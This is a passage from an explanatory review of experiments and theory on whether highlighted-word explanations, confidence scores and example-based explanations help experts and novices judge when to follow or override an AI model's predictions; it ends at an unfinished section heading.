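Novices might also prefer evidence for a simpler reason, which is that it can give them an answer. In the example that Feng and Boyd-Graber print, the evidence panel names the computer's top guess, while highlights alone give no answer. Someone who has never heard of *Civil Disobedience* can't work out the answer from a few highlighted words, but an expert might need only a hint. If so, highlights help only readers who already partly know the answer. This can't be the whole explanation, because the list of guesses also gave answers but was less useful to novices than evidence.

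The obvious remedy would be to have some experts play alone and some novices compete. Feng and Boyd-Graber instead looked for help that suits everyone. In a later Quizbowl experiment, reported in *Learning to Explain Selectively* (2022), they trained a model to choose which explanation to show for each decision, based on how well people had done with its earlier choices. Both experts and crowdworkers performed better with this help.

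### Discarding bad advice or ignoring good advice

Experts may know enough to discard misleading highlights, or they may be so confident that they ignore useful ones. In both cases they would agree with the machine less often than novices do. Studies can distinguish the two only by reporting agreement separately for the machine's right and wrong answers.

*AI Knows Best?*, the study in which people judged tutors' praise of students, gives both. The participants were 47 trained tutors and 48 people recruited through Prolific, a website for online research. All first studied guidelines and examples of good praise, then judged 20 responses under each of five conditions. The AI was right about 16 of every 20 responses. The table leaves out the two conditions with written reasoning.

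| Help | Group | Accuracy | Same answer as the AI when it was right | Same answer when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Tutors | 69.6% | 74.9% | 51.6% |
| None | Others | 71.4% | 77.7% | 53.6% |
| AI's label | Tutors | 70.3% | 79.4% | 66.0% |
| AI's label | Others | 74.2% | 86.6% | 75.5% |
| Label and highlights | Tutors | 70.7% | 79.8% | 65.4% |
| Label and highlights | Others | 76.2% | 90.1% | 79.2% |

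With the label and highlights, tutors followed the AI's mistakes less often than the others did (65.4% against 79.2%), but they also rejected its correct answers about twice as often (20.2% against 9.9%). Their lower rate of following mistakes may therefore not reflect expert judgement.

Compared with no help, the label and highlights raised tutors' agreement with the AI by about 5 points when it was right and 14 points when it was wrong. For other participants, the increases were 12 and 26 points. Tutors seem to have reacted to the AI much as the others did, but about half as strongly. These results give no evidence that tutors were better at spotting its mistakes.

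Relying less on advice, good or bad, is a poor strategy when most of it is good. If both groups kept these habits, tutors would do better than the other group only with an AI that was right less than about 57% of the time. This AI was right 80% of the time, and nobody did better than that on average.

Most of this concerns the AI's label rather than the highlights. Adding highlights to the label raised accuracy by only 0.4 points for tutors and 2.0 points for non-tutors. This widened the gap between the groups by 1.6 points, which is well within what chance could produce. The results are therefore weak evidence that highlights helped non-tutors more, even though the gap was statistically significant with highlights (p = 0.006) and not with the label alone (p = 0.097). AI assistance as a whole also did not have a significantly different effect on the two groups (p = 0.341).

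*AI Knows Best?* calls its result a paradox of expertise, but the tutors' expertise was experience in a related job, and they were no better at the task than the others when both groups worked without help. The tutors were also much younger (22 on average, against 39), so age or familiarity with online studies might account for part of the difference. The right answers came from two senior tutors and a learning scientist, so a tutor who judged carefully but had different ideas about good praise would count as wrong.

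### Experts who really were better at the task

Journalists checking the news are a better example of skill. Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, asked 27 journalists and 406 crowdworkers to rate the truthfulness of eight news items, first alone and then with a rating from a simulated AI. One group saw only the AI's rating, another also saw highlights and a readability score, and a third saw a written explanation. The researchers chose the highlights by hand, marking passages relevant to the article's truthfulness in yellow and emotional language in cyan.

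The simulated AI was right on six of the eight items, or 75%.

| Group | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 88% | 89% |
| Crowdworkers | 73% | 82% |

These figures combine all three versions of the AI. Crowdworkers improved significantly and did better than the AI alone, a rare case of complementary performance. This is probably partly because the researchers put the AI's two mistakes on items that were clearly true or clearly fake, so that people could spot them more easily.

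Journalists barely changed, since they were already more accurate than the AI and had little to learn from it. They were also less inclined than crowdworkers to go along with its two wrong ratings, as the first reading would predict. But a journalist who already knows that a story is false can reject the rating without looking at the highlights, so this doesn't show that journalists judge highlights better.

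With highlights, journalists were significantly more accurate than crowdworkers (p = 0.02). With written explanations, the difference was not significant (p = 0.32), because the crowdworkers had nearly caught up. However, only nine journalists saw highlights, which is too few to conclude much about experts, and each was scored on only eight items. *Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025), a later report on the experiment, found that explanations made the system seem clearer and more useful but didn't consistently improve performance.

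### Experience with AI

Someone can be wary of AI without knowing anything about the task. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?*, asked people to predict whether university students would graduate or drop out, using a table of grades, debts and family background. For each of 15 students, participants made a first choice, saw the AI's suggestion and then made a final choice. The AI was right about 11 of the students.

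The analysis covers 283 people. Of these, 72 saw no explanation, 74 saw highlights, 74 saw a written explanation and 63 saw a bar chart. All three explanations gave the same information about which facts had counted most. The highlights coloured table cells red or green, so they only loosely resemble highlighted words in running text.

Participants were right 65.5% of the time at first and 72.3% after seeing the AI's suggestion. When the AI disagreed with them, they switched to its answer in 42.9% of cases. Highlights multiplied the odds of switching by about 1.5, but this effect was not significant (95% confidence interval 0.6 to 3.4). Bar charts multiplied the odds by 4.9 and written explanations by 6.5. Among people who said they had experience with AI, written explanations multiplied the odds by only about 1.8. Experience with AI did not significantly change the effect of highlights.

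Across all types of explanation, people with AI experience were less easily misled, but they also took less good advice:

| Switched to the AI's answer when | With AI experience | Without AI experience |
|---|---|---|
| The AI was right and they were wrong | 47.1% | 51.0% |
| The AI was wrong and they were right | 32.3% | 40.2% |

The drop is larger for bad advice (8 points) than for good (4 points), so people with AI experience may have been slightly more discerning as well as more sceptical. Spillner and colleagues report these rates but do not test whether AI experience affected them.

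The whole analysis is exploratory. The researchers had planned to study how the presentation of explanations affects trust, but changed their plan when they found that people often barely read them. They had hidden an attention check inside one explanation, and 87% of the participants shown that explanation failed the check. It was in an easy case where the AI agreed with everyone's first choice, so people had little reason to keep reading. Participants also spent about half as long on their final decision when the AI agreed with them as when it didn't. If experts' first choices are right more often, they may skip most explanations of correct predictions and mainly read explanations of predictions they disagree with.

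### Professionals at work

Other recent studies of professionals either include no novices or compare the groups in a way that doesn't answer the question. In *XSearch* (2026), developers chose which piece of code matched a request. Those who saw the request's key concepts and the matching code highlighted were right 80.0% of the time, compared with 69.5% for those without highlights. Developers of intermediate experience did better with highlights (85%) than experts did without them, but this doesn't show which group gained more from highlights.

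Clinicians prefer some kinds of highlights to others. Hou and Wang (2025), in *Explainable AI for Clinical Outcome Prediction*, surveyed 32 clinicians, mostly nurses, about a model that uses admission notes to predict whether intensive-care patients will die in hospital. Twenty-one complained that highlights based on the model's attention had little to do with the outcome, and several disliked the highlighting of words such as "of" and "with". Nobody ranked these highlights first, while 12 preferred highlights from LIME and 15 preferred reasons written by a language model.

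These clinicians could evidently spot useless highlights, but Hou and Wang didn't measure whether any of the explanations improved the clinicians' decisions. The clinicians may have liked highlights that confirmed what they already believed, even though such highlights gave them no new information. Fourteen of them said that the words LIME picked out matched their own thinking.

Marks can also direct professionals to something they have missed. The software in *CARE* (2026) flags sentences in a medical document that an AI-written summary has left out. In a trial, clinicians marked 60.3% of the true omissions with these flags and 50.4% without them (p = 0.08). The result is preliminary because the trial had only three clinicians, all co-authors of the paper.

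Professionals may gain more in speed than in accuracy from highlights. *Explainability and Hate Speech* (Calabrese, Neves and colleagues, 2024) tested 25 professional content moderators from Snapchat. Each judged 800 posts without help, 800 with a general description of the rule that the post supposedly broke, and 800 with coloured tags on the post. The tags showed, for example, which words named the target and which contained a dehumanising comparison. Unlike ordinary highlights, they gave a reason as well as a location.

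The tags saved moderators 1.34 seconds per post, or 7.4% of their time, while the general descriptions saved no time. Tags did not significantly change accuracy, even on posts where the researchers had deliberately attached a wrong explanation. In the tutoring experiment, by contrast, tutors took 11.1 seconds with highlights, nearly double the 5.9 seconds they took with the label alone.

One reason for the difference may be that the moderators' tags were mostly accurate. People had written the explanations because the best available model was too unreliable. Only about one post in five came with a false alarm or a wrong explanation. Even so, only nine of the 25 moderators became significantly faster with tags, while 13 showed no clear change and three became slower. Those three had all started with the tagged posts, so they may still have been getting used to the material.

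When asked afterwards, 80% of the moderators said they had looked at the general descriptions only when in doubt, and 12% said they had ignored them. But 60% said they had used the tags consistently, and 8% said they had ignored them. So these experts made more use of information about the specific post than of text that repeated a policy they knew by heart.

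## Why would highlights depend on what a person already believes about the task?

Experts and novices differ in so many ways that comparing them can't show what a person must know before highlights become useful. In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng, Sharma and Tan argue on theoretical grounds that people can learn only about the model from highlights alone. To learn anything about the truth, people also need intuition, which the paper defines as whatever a person knows or believes about the task, rightly or wrongly. For example, the belief that older defendants reoffend less is an intuition about predicting crime, and the ability to understand English is an intuition about judging whether a review is positive. The ability to tell red from green doesn't count, because it isn't specific to the task.

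### Three functions and a person's guess at each

The framework starts with three functions of an item X, such as a hotel review. The true rule f gives the right label, the model g gives the predicted label, and the error function z equals 1 if the two labels differ and 0 if they agree. Each function has a counterpart in the person's mind.

| Question about the item | Reality | Person's guess |
|---|---|---|
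| What is the right label? | f(X) | fᴴ(X) |
| What label does the model give? | g(X) | gᴴ(X) |
| Is the model wrong? | z(X) | zᴴ(X) |

Someone who thought the "Chicago" review was genuine, and assumed the model would label it genuine too, would be wrong about both the review and the model's prediction, but right that the model made no error.

Chen and colleagues reviewed 32 papers with experiments on explanations and found that every measure of understanding concerned at least one of these guesses. Asking people to classify reviews measures the first guess, and asking them to predict the model's output measures the second. When people can see the model's label, their decision to accept or reject it measures the third.

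A causal diagram connects these quantities, with arrows from causes to effects. The item and the model determine the predicted label, and the predicted and true labels determine whether the model has made an error. The item and the person's intuitions determine all three of the person's guesses. No arrow leads from the true label to any guess, so the guesses track the truth only if the intuitions do. The diagram also doesn't specify how the guesses affect each other. A person might decide that a review is fake and conclude that the model is wrong, or distrust the model first and change their answer as a result.

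An operation called "show" gives a person one of the real quantities, which makes their guess equal to it and deletes every other arrow into that guess. For example, once people see the predicted label, they know g(X), whatever they expected it to be. Chen and colleagues treat an emulation task as one that shows people the true label, because people's own answers define the true label. If people also see the predicted label, they can spot any error by comparing the two, so highlights add nothing on that item.

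In a discovery task, people who see the predicted label still have to guess the correct label and whether the model is wrong. If there are only two labels, these are the same guess, because anyone who thinks the model is wrong must choose the other label. So if accuracy improves, the results can't show whether people got better at judging the model or at judging the reviews.

### What the theorems claim

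Theorem 1 holds that when people can't see the predicted label, an explanation derived from g alone can improve their guess about it. Theorem 2 holds that when people can see the predicted label, such an explanation can't improve their understanding of the true label or of the model's errors beyond what they already get from the predicted label. A corollary is that complementary performance is impossible in discovery tasks without some assumption about people's intuitions.

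In the proof of Theorem 1, highlights and labels both come from g, so the highlights carry information about the label. A person can get this information by counting the red and green words.

Someone who knew both the review and the model completely could work out the highlights themselves, so seeing them would reveal nothing new about whether the review is fake. Most people know only the model's label, so for them the proof of Theorem 2 must also assume that this label is the best one g can provide. Under that assumption, the highlights can't contain evidence that would have improved the label. People without any intuitions can therefore do no better than copy the label, whether or not they see highlights.

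Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien that knows no human language and has to sort texts by topic. The alien sees "basketball" highlighted in a text that the model has labelled as sport. It learns that the model associates this word with sport, which may help it predict the model's other labels. But because the word is only a string of bits to the alien, it doesn't know whether basketball has anything to do with sport and can't judge whether the label makes sense.

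In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) prove that explanations don't help someone at the opposite extreme either, a perfectly rational person who knows how every feature of a text relates to the truth. Explanations are calculated from the text and the predicted label, which this person already has. Even the label is redundant if the person can see everything the model saw. Since the alien can't use highlights either, the people they could help are those in between, who know something about the task but don't make full use of the text.

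These results concern the information an explanation contains, which *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) also distinguishes from how well people use it. In Lai and Tan's experiment on fake reviews, people who saw only the predicted label would have done much better by always copying it, so highlights could help just by persuading them to copy it more often. Guo and colleagues reanalysed this experiment and estimated that real highlights raised accuracy by 10 points over the label alone (95% confidence interval 7 to 13), while random highlights raised it by 7 points (3 to 10). Random highlighting adds no evidence about the review, so most of the benefit probably came from greater trust in the label. This is consistent with Theorem 2, because copying a visible label requires no new information.

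Explanations don't always persuade people. In an experiment in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants reached 49.8% accuracy after seeing the AI's answer and 48.8% after also seeing an explanation. This fits Theorem 2 but is a weak test of it. The AI was right about 76% of the time, so an explanation could have raised accuracy a lot just by making people more willing to agree with the AI.

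### How beliefs about the task can expose an error

Chen and colleagues describe two intuitions that can help people use highlights as evidence about a model's errors. The first, relevance, is a belief about whether a feature should matter. Someone who thinks race should play no part in predicting crime will distrust a prediction that relies on it. The second, mechanism, is a belief about whether a feature should raise or lower the predicted outcome. Someone who thinks education makes people less likely to reoffend will distrust a model that predicts reoffending because a defendant is well educated.

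Signed highlights let people check both whether a word should matter and which label it should support. Suppose the model marks "bathroom" in red, as evidence that a review is fake. Someone who remembers the hotel-review tutorial's guidelines would expect this word in genuine reviews, so the colour should make them doubt the model. With an unsigned highlight and no predicted label, they could judge only whether "bathroom" should matter.

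*Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023) studied people who thought aloud while making decisions with AI help. By its own account, its list of intuitions may be incomplete, and people who don't have to explain their thinking may engage less with explanations.

An intuition improves decisions only if it makes people doubt the model more often when the model is wrong than when it is right. Distrusting "Chicago" as a clue doesn't help, because the word is good evidence of a fake in the hotel reviews.

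Beliefs about fairness can also mislead people about when an AI is wrong. In *Explanations, Fairness, and Appropriate Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kuehl, 2022), people predicted occupations from short biographies with an AI's help. According to McCombs School of Business' *When Should Humans Override AI?*, they were 4.5 percentage points more likely to override the AI when the explanation highlighted gender instead of words relevant to the task. Those overrides were no more accurate than the others. People may have good reasons to object to a model that uses gender, but objecting didn't help them find its mistakes.

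A surprising highlight might also teach people a new intuition. After seeing "Chicago" in red several times, a reader might work out why people who invent a stay so often name the city. The diagram shows this as an arrow from the explanation to the person's intuitions at the next step.

A reader who memorises "Chicago means fake" has learned part of g, and following g's rules perfectly would only make them as accurate as the model. Someone who understands why naming Chicago suggests a fake review can do better than the model. They might recognise that a review which names Chicago but also complains about noise from a particular side street is probably genuine, even if the model labels it fake. The theorems allow for this because the reader is using knowledge of how people write when they make things up.

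### How good an intuition has to be

Suppose a model labels 80 of 100 items correctly, and a person overrides half of its errors and a tenth of its correct answers. If there are only two possible labels, overriding an error always corrects it. The person fixes 10 of the 20 errors and spoils 8 of the 80 correct answers, which leaves 82 correct, 2 more than the model alone.

To generalise, let a be the model's accuracy, p the share of its errors that the person overrides, and q the share of its correct answers that they override. The person's accuracy is

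a(1 − q) + (1 − a)p = a + (1 − a)p − aq

They beat the model if (1 − a)p is greater than aq. Dividing both by (1 − a)q gives the break-even rule:

p/q > a/(1 − a)

This person's ratio is 0.5/0.1 = 5, which is just above the 4 they need when the model is 80% accurate. The table applies the same override rates to other models.

| Model's accuracy | Ratio needed | Correct answers kept | Errors fixed | Person's total | Gain over the model |
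|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.5 | 54 | 20 | 74 | +14 |
| 80% | 4 | 72 | 10 | 82 | +2 |
| 90% | 9 | 81 | 5 | 86 | −4 |

The person is equally good at telling the model's errors from its correct answers in every row, but the result ranges from a gain of 14 points to a loss of 4. This is a good reason to distinguish how people rely on a model from how good their decisions are. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2023) identifies confusing the two as a common mistake in this research.

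Put more simply, the rule requires more than half of a person's overrides to be right. At 80% accuracy, the person overrides the model 18 times and is right 10 times. The alien can't beat the model because it has no information about errors, so on average it overrides the same share of correct and incorrect answers, and its ratio is 1. If the model is right more than half the time, every extra override lowers the alien's expected score, and its best choice is never to override.

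Knowing something about the task doesn't guarantee success either. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) asked 240 people with experience of buying or evaluating used cars whether the prices in adverts were reasonable. Participants had advice from an AI that was right 75% of the time, so they needed a ratio above 3 to beat it. The table compares those who saw only the overall advice with those who also saw separate assessments of the photographs and specifications. Both groups were given written explanations.

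| Help | Errors overridden | Correct answers overridden | Ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 43.8% | 32.2% | 1.4 | 61.8% |
| Separate assessments and explanations | 35.4% | 22.6% | 1.6 | 66.9% |

The fuller help raised accuracy by about five points, but people still did worse than the AI. They improved mainly because they overrode it less often, so they also missed more of its errors. Across all four versions of the help, fewer than a third of overrides were right. These explanations were sentences about cars instead of highlighted words, but with any kind of help, overriding less often can raise accuracy if most overrides are wrong.

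*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) proposes that explanations can help a person and an AI together outperform either alone only to the extent that they let the person verify the AI's answer. It also proposes that most explanations of a model's reasoning don't allow this. Highlighted words in a hotel review can't verify that the reviewer stayed there, so on this view they should do little to help people detect fake reviews.

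Guo and colleagues disagree, pointing out that information can be useful without revealing the answer. For instance, it can warn people that a model is unreliable so that they draw on their own knowledge. The break-even rule supports them on this point, since a suspicion that is right 60% of the time would be enough to beat the model. Verifying the answer would guarantee good overrides, but people don't need to if their intuitions are good enough. However, the used-car results give little reason to think that highlights often prompt such suspicions.

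### Does a confidence score break the theorem?

Theorem 2 applies only to one item at a time, and only when the person has already seen the label and has no other information about when the model errs. The last condition may not hold if the person also sees a confidence score, which estimates the chance that the label is right.

Suppose the model reports 90% confidence on 50 items and gets 45 right, and reports 70% on another 50 and gets 35 right. These scores are calibrated, meaning they match how often the model is right. Without the scores, the alien's best estimate is that every label has a 20% chance of being wrong. The scores let it estimate 10% for the first 50 items and 30% for the rest. A constant estimate can't track errors, but these new estimates have a correlation of 0.25 with them. The alien now understands the model's errors better, and Chen and colleagues use this kind of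 correlation to define improvement in Theorem 2.

The alien still can't beat the model. Even on the items where the model is less confident, its label is right 35 times out of 50. If the alien overrode all 50, it would catch 15 of the 20 errors but reject 35 of the 80 correct answers, lowering its score from 80 to 60. The ratio of its override rates would be about 1.7, well short of the 4 needed to break even. The same applies to any model that always chooses the more likely of two labels, because its calibrated confidence never falls below 50%.

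The score therefore contradicts the claim about understanding errors but not the claim about accuracy. Someone could defend the first claim by requiring a yes-or-no verdict on each label and counting the correct ones, since the alien's best verdict would still be "no error" every time. But Chen and colleagues say that readers can also interpret error in terms of probabilities, and under that interpretation the claim is too strong.

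A defender of the theorem could fairly object that a calibrated score doesn't come from g alone, because someone has to compare the model's predictions with the true labels to learn that "70%" means the model is right 70% of the time. Chen and colleagues themselves recommend adding information about errors to explanations, for example by telling people that the model is 90% accurate when "Chicago" is an important word.

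However, highlights could reveal the same kind of information. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) suggest in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* that an explanation may look ambivalent when the model is unsure, because no feature stands out. If a review contains equally strong red and green words, a linear classifier's score may be close to zero. A reader who understood none of the words, but knew that the model makes more errors when the colours are evenly balanced, could use them as a rough confidence score.

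Zhang and colleagues tested confidence scores and explanations with people who used census data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. The model was right on 75% of the chosen items, and people alone on 65%. In the first experiment, with 72 participants, those who saw confidence scores relied on the model more when its confidence was high (p < 0.001 for the difference in pattern), but their accuracy didn't improve significantly. In the second experiment, nine people saw coloured bars that showed how much each fact had contributed to the prediction. The bars didn't help them adjust their trust to the model's confidence or make them more accurate, though nine people are too few to rule out a benefit.

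People could tell from the scores when to be suspicious, but they were less accurate than the model at every level of confidence, so replacing its answers with their own didn't help. The problem can be worse with more than two possible answers, because spotting an error doesn't reveal which of the others is right. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, the AI was wrong on 76 of 122 low-confidence items, and unaided people answered only 19.3% of those 76 correctly. At that rate, someone who spotted all 76 errors and answered those items without help would fix only about 15.

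## Do people's intuitions change how they act on highlights?

In *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding*, Chen, Feng, Sharma and Tan followed their theory with an experiment. They needed some people with beliefs about the task and others with none, so they used a single task and hid the feature names from the second group.

### Hiding what the features mean

The researchers recruited 242 people on Prolific and asked each of them to decide whether the people in eight profiles earned more or less than $50,000 a year. Each profile gave only the person's education and age, along with a prediction attributed to an AI and a highlight on the fact that had supposedly decided it. The researchers wrote the predictions and highlights themselves instead of using a real classifier, so that they could control how well each one fitted people's beliefs.

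The researchers renamed education and age "feature A" and "feature B" for 106 participants and replaced the values with numbers such as 0.85 and 0.13. The other 136 saw the real names and first answered questions about their beliefs. The researchers were looking for two intuitions, one about relevance (education matters more than age) and one about mechanism (income rises with both). Only 70 of the 136 held both, so people who design highlights can't assume that everyone shares such intuitions.

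People who saw anonymous features agreed with 70.6% of the predictions, compared with 54.3% for people who saw the feature names (p < 0.001). Chen and colleagues conclude that people without intuitions tend to follow the AI. That is plausible, but the size of the gap depends on the choice of profiles, which all described either people in their twenties with master's degrees or people in their late forties who had left education after middle school. In half of the predictions, the AI gave someone with a master's degree a low income or someone who had left after middle school a high one. A person who judged income mainly by education and ignored the AI would therefore agree with it half the time, so 54.3% is close to the agreement we would expect if people followed their own judgement.

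The paper's figures for the anonymous group also conflict. A breakdown in the appendix puts that group's agreement between 39% and 49% on every type of profile, averaging 45%, which would reverse the result. The mistake is probably in the breakdown, because some of its percentages don't correspond to a whole number of people out of 106. Still, the first result is less secure than its p-value suggests.

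Even if it is right, it provides little evidence about highlights. Hiding the names stopped people from judging the highlight, but also from forming any opinion about the person's income. The results for the 70 people who held both intuitions are more informative.

| Prediction | Highlighted fact | Fits relevance? | Fits mechanism? | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As these people would expect | Education | Yes | Yes | 90.7% |
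| As these people would expect | Age | No | No | 83.6% |
| The opposite | Age | No | Yes | 25.0% |
| The opposite | Education | Yes | No | 22.1% |

If the prediction for a 24-year-old with a master's degree is high income, highlighting education makes sense, but highlighting age implies that the person earns a lot because they are young, which contradicts both intuitions. The prediction is the same in both cases, so the 7.1-point difference in agreement (p = 0.017) must come from the highlight.

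The much larger drop to 25.0% or 22.1% can't be attributed to the highlight in the same way, because in those rows the prediction itself contradicts what people believe. They would probably have rejected it without a highlight. The last two rows share the same predictions, but each highlight fits one intuition and violates the other, so comparing them doesn't show what happens when a highlight fits people's intuitions.

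The 7.1-point difference comes from only ten decisions. Each of the 70 people judged two profiles of each type, making 140 decisions per row, and they agreed with the AI 127 times when the highlight fitted and 117 times when it didn't. Eight of the ten extra agreements involved the young graduates. The prediction mattered far more than the highlight. When the AI predicted a low income for a graduate or a high one for somebody with little education, people agreed only a quarter of the time, even when the highlight gave a sensible reason based on age.

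The experiment measured only how often people agreed with the AI, so we can't tell whether the ten extra rejections improved their decisions. With two possible answers, they would do so only if the AI was wrong in more than half of those cases.

### Listening to people as they decide

Agreement rates don't show why someone accepts or rejects a prediction. For *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2023), Valerie Chen, Liao, Vaughan and Bansal asked 26 people to think aloud as they decided. Half used nine facts from a census record to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000. The other half read online biographies and judged whether each person was a psychologist, physician, surgeon, teacher or professor. Nearly three-quarters of the participants had graduate degrees, and 42% considered themselves experts in machine learning.

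Each participant judged 16 items without the AI, then judged the same 16 in a new order with the AI's prediction and an explanation. Eight items had feature-based explanations. In the income task, bars showed how far each fact had pushed the prediction up or down. In the biographies, LIME highlighted words in red if they supported the predicted profession and in blue if they supported another. The other eight items had example-based explanations, which showed the two most similar items from the training data with the model's predictions and the correct answers. The researchers deliberately included many errors, so the AI was right on only 10 of the 16 items.

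Without AI help, people judged 61.1% of incomes and 60.0% of biographies correctly. Each row below covers 104 decisions made with AI help; the AI was wrong in 39 and right in 65.

| Task and explanation | AI errors that people corrected | Correct AI answers that people rejected | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income, bars | 7 of 39 | 9 of 65 | 60.6% |
| Income, similar examples | 15 of 39 | 6 of 65 | 71.1% |
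| Biographies, highlighted words | 9 of 39 | 7 of 65 | 64.4% |
| Biographies, similar examples | 19 of 39 | 10 of 65 | 71.2% |

With highlighted words, people gave 11 more correct answers than they had alone on the biographies the AI got right, but 8 fewer on those it got wrong, a net gain of three correct answers out of 104. Participants never saw the AI's prediction without an explanation, so we can't tell how much of this shift towards the AI came from the highlights rather than from seeing its answer.

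### Three kinds of intuition

Valerie Chen and colleagues identified three kinds of intuition in what participants said. The first was a feeling about the answer. One participant, who knew that some truck drivers earn good money, said, "I'm actually going to ignore the AI prediction." People with a weak feeling examined the explanation more closely and usually followed the AI if they found nothing wrong with it.

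Correct intuitions about the answer helped people. When the AI got a biography with highlights wrong, people ended up with the correct profession in 7 of the 17 cases where they had known it before, but in only 2 of the 22 where they hadn't. Wrong intuitions also did harm, since in 5 of the 7 cases where people rejected a correct prediction, their own earlier answer had been wrong.

The second kind of intuition concerned features, and was often subtler than a judgment about whether one word mattered. A participant reading about an "adjunct clinical lecturer" noticed that the model had marked "university" but not "adjunct", and took this as a sign that "professor" was wrong. Others inferred a person's career stage from their age, education and job together. In the income task, however, some people rejected correct predictions because of small details, such as the exact length of a bar.

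People sometimes accepted the AI's prediction even when they disagreed with its highlights. In ten cases, people had classified a biography correctly on their own but got it wrong when shown the AI's mistaken prediction and highlights. In three of these cases they said they had little idea of the answer, and in three they found the highlights convincing. In the other four they objected to the highlights, for instance because the marked words seemed meaningless, but went along with the AI anyway. People could also adjust their ideas to fit the prediction. One participant saw medical words highlighted under the prediction "professor", decided that the person might be a professor of medicine, and accepted the answer.

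The third kind of intuition was about when AI is unreliable. Some participants distrusted predictions that relied on gender, or thought the model would struggle with an oddly written biography. A few noticed when the colours showed evenly balanced evidence for and against a prediction, which could in theory give an attentive reader a rough idea of the model's confidence.

That signal was there in the biographies, but hardly anyone used it. The researchers singled out the quarter of items on which the weights for and against the prediction were most evenly balanced. According to the published counts, the AI was wrong in 21 of the 31 decisions on such biographies, compared with 18 of the 73 on the rest. Yet people corrected about the same share of its errors in both groups (5 of 21 and 4 of 18). Across both tasks, participants mentioned the balance in only two of the cases where they had started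 with the right answer and the AI was wrong.

Similar examples made the model's errors much easier to spot. In all ten decisions where the model had misclassified both of the similar biographies, its prediction for the new one was also wrong, and people found the right answer in nine of them. But those examples came with their correct answers, which reveal something about when the model fails. Highlights computed from the model alone don't contain that information. Examples therefore helped more in this study partly because they gave people more evidence, and not only because they presented it in a way that suits human intuition.

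The highlights may also have made intuitions harder to form. One participant said the display led them to "scan the pink, scan the blue" instead of reading more of the text. Another said it made them think less. Even so, 11 of the 26 participants preferred feature-based explanations, while 10 preferred examples. Of the 11 who preferred feature-based explanations, 7 had done better with examples.

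The accuracy figures are only suggestive because each task had just 13 people, and the researchers call that part of their analysis exploratory. People missed a surprising number of errors even while thinking aloud.

### A familiar task and an unfamiliar one

In a larger study, *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) compared a task that people feel they understand with one they don't. They asked 782 people to predict whether criminal defendants would reoffend within two years, and 561 to predict whether spruce or fir was the main kind of tree in an area of forest. In a pilot study, 83% of participants said they knew more about predicting reoffending.

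The researchers assigned people at random to one of five conditions:

- No explanation accompanied the prediction.
- Feature importance showed how much the model relied on each feature overall.
- Feature contribution showed how far each feature had pushed this particular prediction, and in which direction. It is the closest of the five to signed highlights.
- Nearest neighbours were similar cases from the data.
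- Counterfactuals showed what would have to be different for the model to change its prediction.

Each participant judged 32 cases. For each case, they made a prediction, saw the model's prediction with or without an explanation, and then gave a final answer. The model was confident on some cases and not on others.

Wang and Yin judged the explanations by whether they helped people understand the model better, recognise when it was uncertain, and follow it when it was right but not when it was wrong (calibrated trust). They tested understanding in an exit survey, with questions such as which feature had influenced the model's predictions most.

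In the forest task, many of the explanations met none of the three aims. In the reoffending task, feature contribution met more of them than the other explanations did. Even in the reoffending task, counterfactuals did not appear to improve calibrated trust, although many researchers think they resemble the way people explain things to each other. *Effects of Explanations in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, a longer follow-up by the same researchers, added a third experiment and a more complex model and found the same pattern.

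This is the best evidence that the same kind of explanation can work on a familiar task (crime) and fail on an unfamiliar one (forests), and it fits the idea that people need intuitions to use an explanation. But the two tasks also have different features and models, and one may be harder. Because familiarity wasn't randomly assigned, any of these differences could have produced the result.

The pilot also measured how much people thought they knew. Most people have opinions about who reoffends, and some of those opinions are wrong, so this measure would count someone with a confident but mistaken theory of crime as knowledgeable.

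Examples came out ahead in the think-aloud study but not in Wang and Yin's. Valerie Chen and colleagues suggest that the results differ because Wang and Yin showed only examples that the model had classified correctly, so people could not learn from them that the model tended to fail on similar cases.

### What carries over from tables to words

Apart from the biographies, all of this evidence comes from tables. Every case in a table has the same few features, so people can form an opinion about age or education once and apply it each time. A review may contain a hundred different words, and few readers have a view on whether "on" or "very" suggests a fake. Even when they do, a word's meaning depends on the words around it, as with "adjunct" and "university". Participants who read biographies also tended to treat a highlighted word as either relevant or irrelevant, while those who saw bars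 commented on how much each fact should count.

Intuitions should also affect how people act on highlighted text, since a reader can find a highlighted word sensible or absurd just as easily as a highlighted fact. But the 7-point effect in the income experiment is a poor guide to the size of the effect in text. That experiment highlighted one of two facts, so a bad choice was hard to miss. When ten words are highlighted in a review, some will usually look reasonable, and a reader who wants to agree with the model can focus on those.

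Experiments with text suggest that having intuitions about a task is not enough for highlights to help. Carton, Mei and Resnick (2020), in *Feature-Based Explanations Don't Help People Detect Misclassifications of Online Toxicity*, asked people to predict whether others would consider a social media post toxic, with advice from an unreliable model. Highlights didn't help people find the model's mistakes, even though almost everyone has a sense of what counts as an insult. One possible reason is that anyone who can recognise an insult will spot it in a short post without help.

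Highlights did help in a different setting, a search tool that sorts documents into categories automatically. Qu, Arguello and Wang (2021) found in *A Study of Explainability Features to Scrutinize Faceted Filtering Results* that highlighted sentences helped people reject documents the tool had put in the wrong category. Reading the highlighted sentence can be enough to tell whether a document belongs, and *In Search of Verifiability* treats this kind of checking as essential. People need little intuition beyond an understanding of the category. However, *Understanding the Cognitive Influences of Interpretability Features* (Qu, Arguello and Wang, 2023) later found that such aids sometimes led people into mistakes.

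### Does acting on intuition improve decisions?

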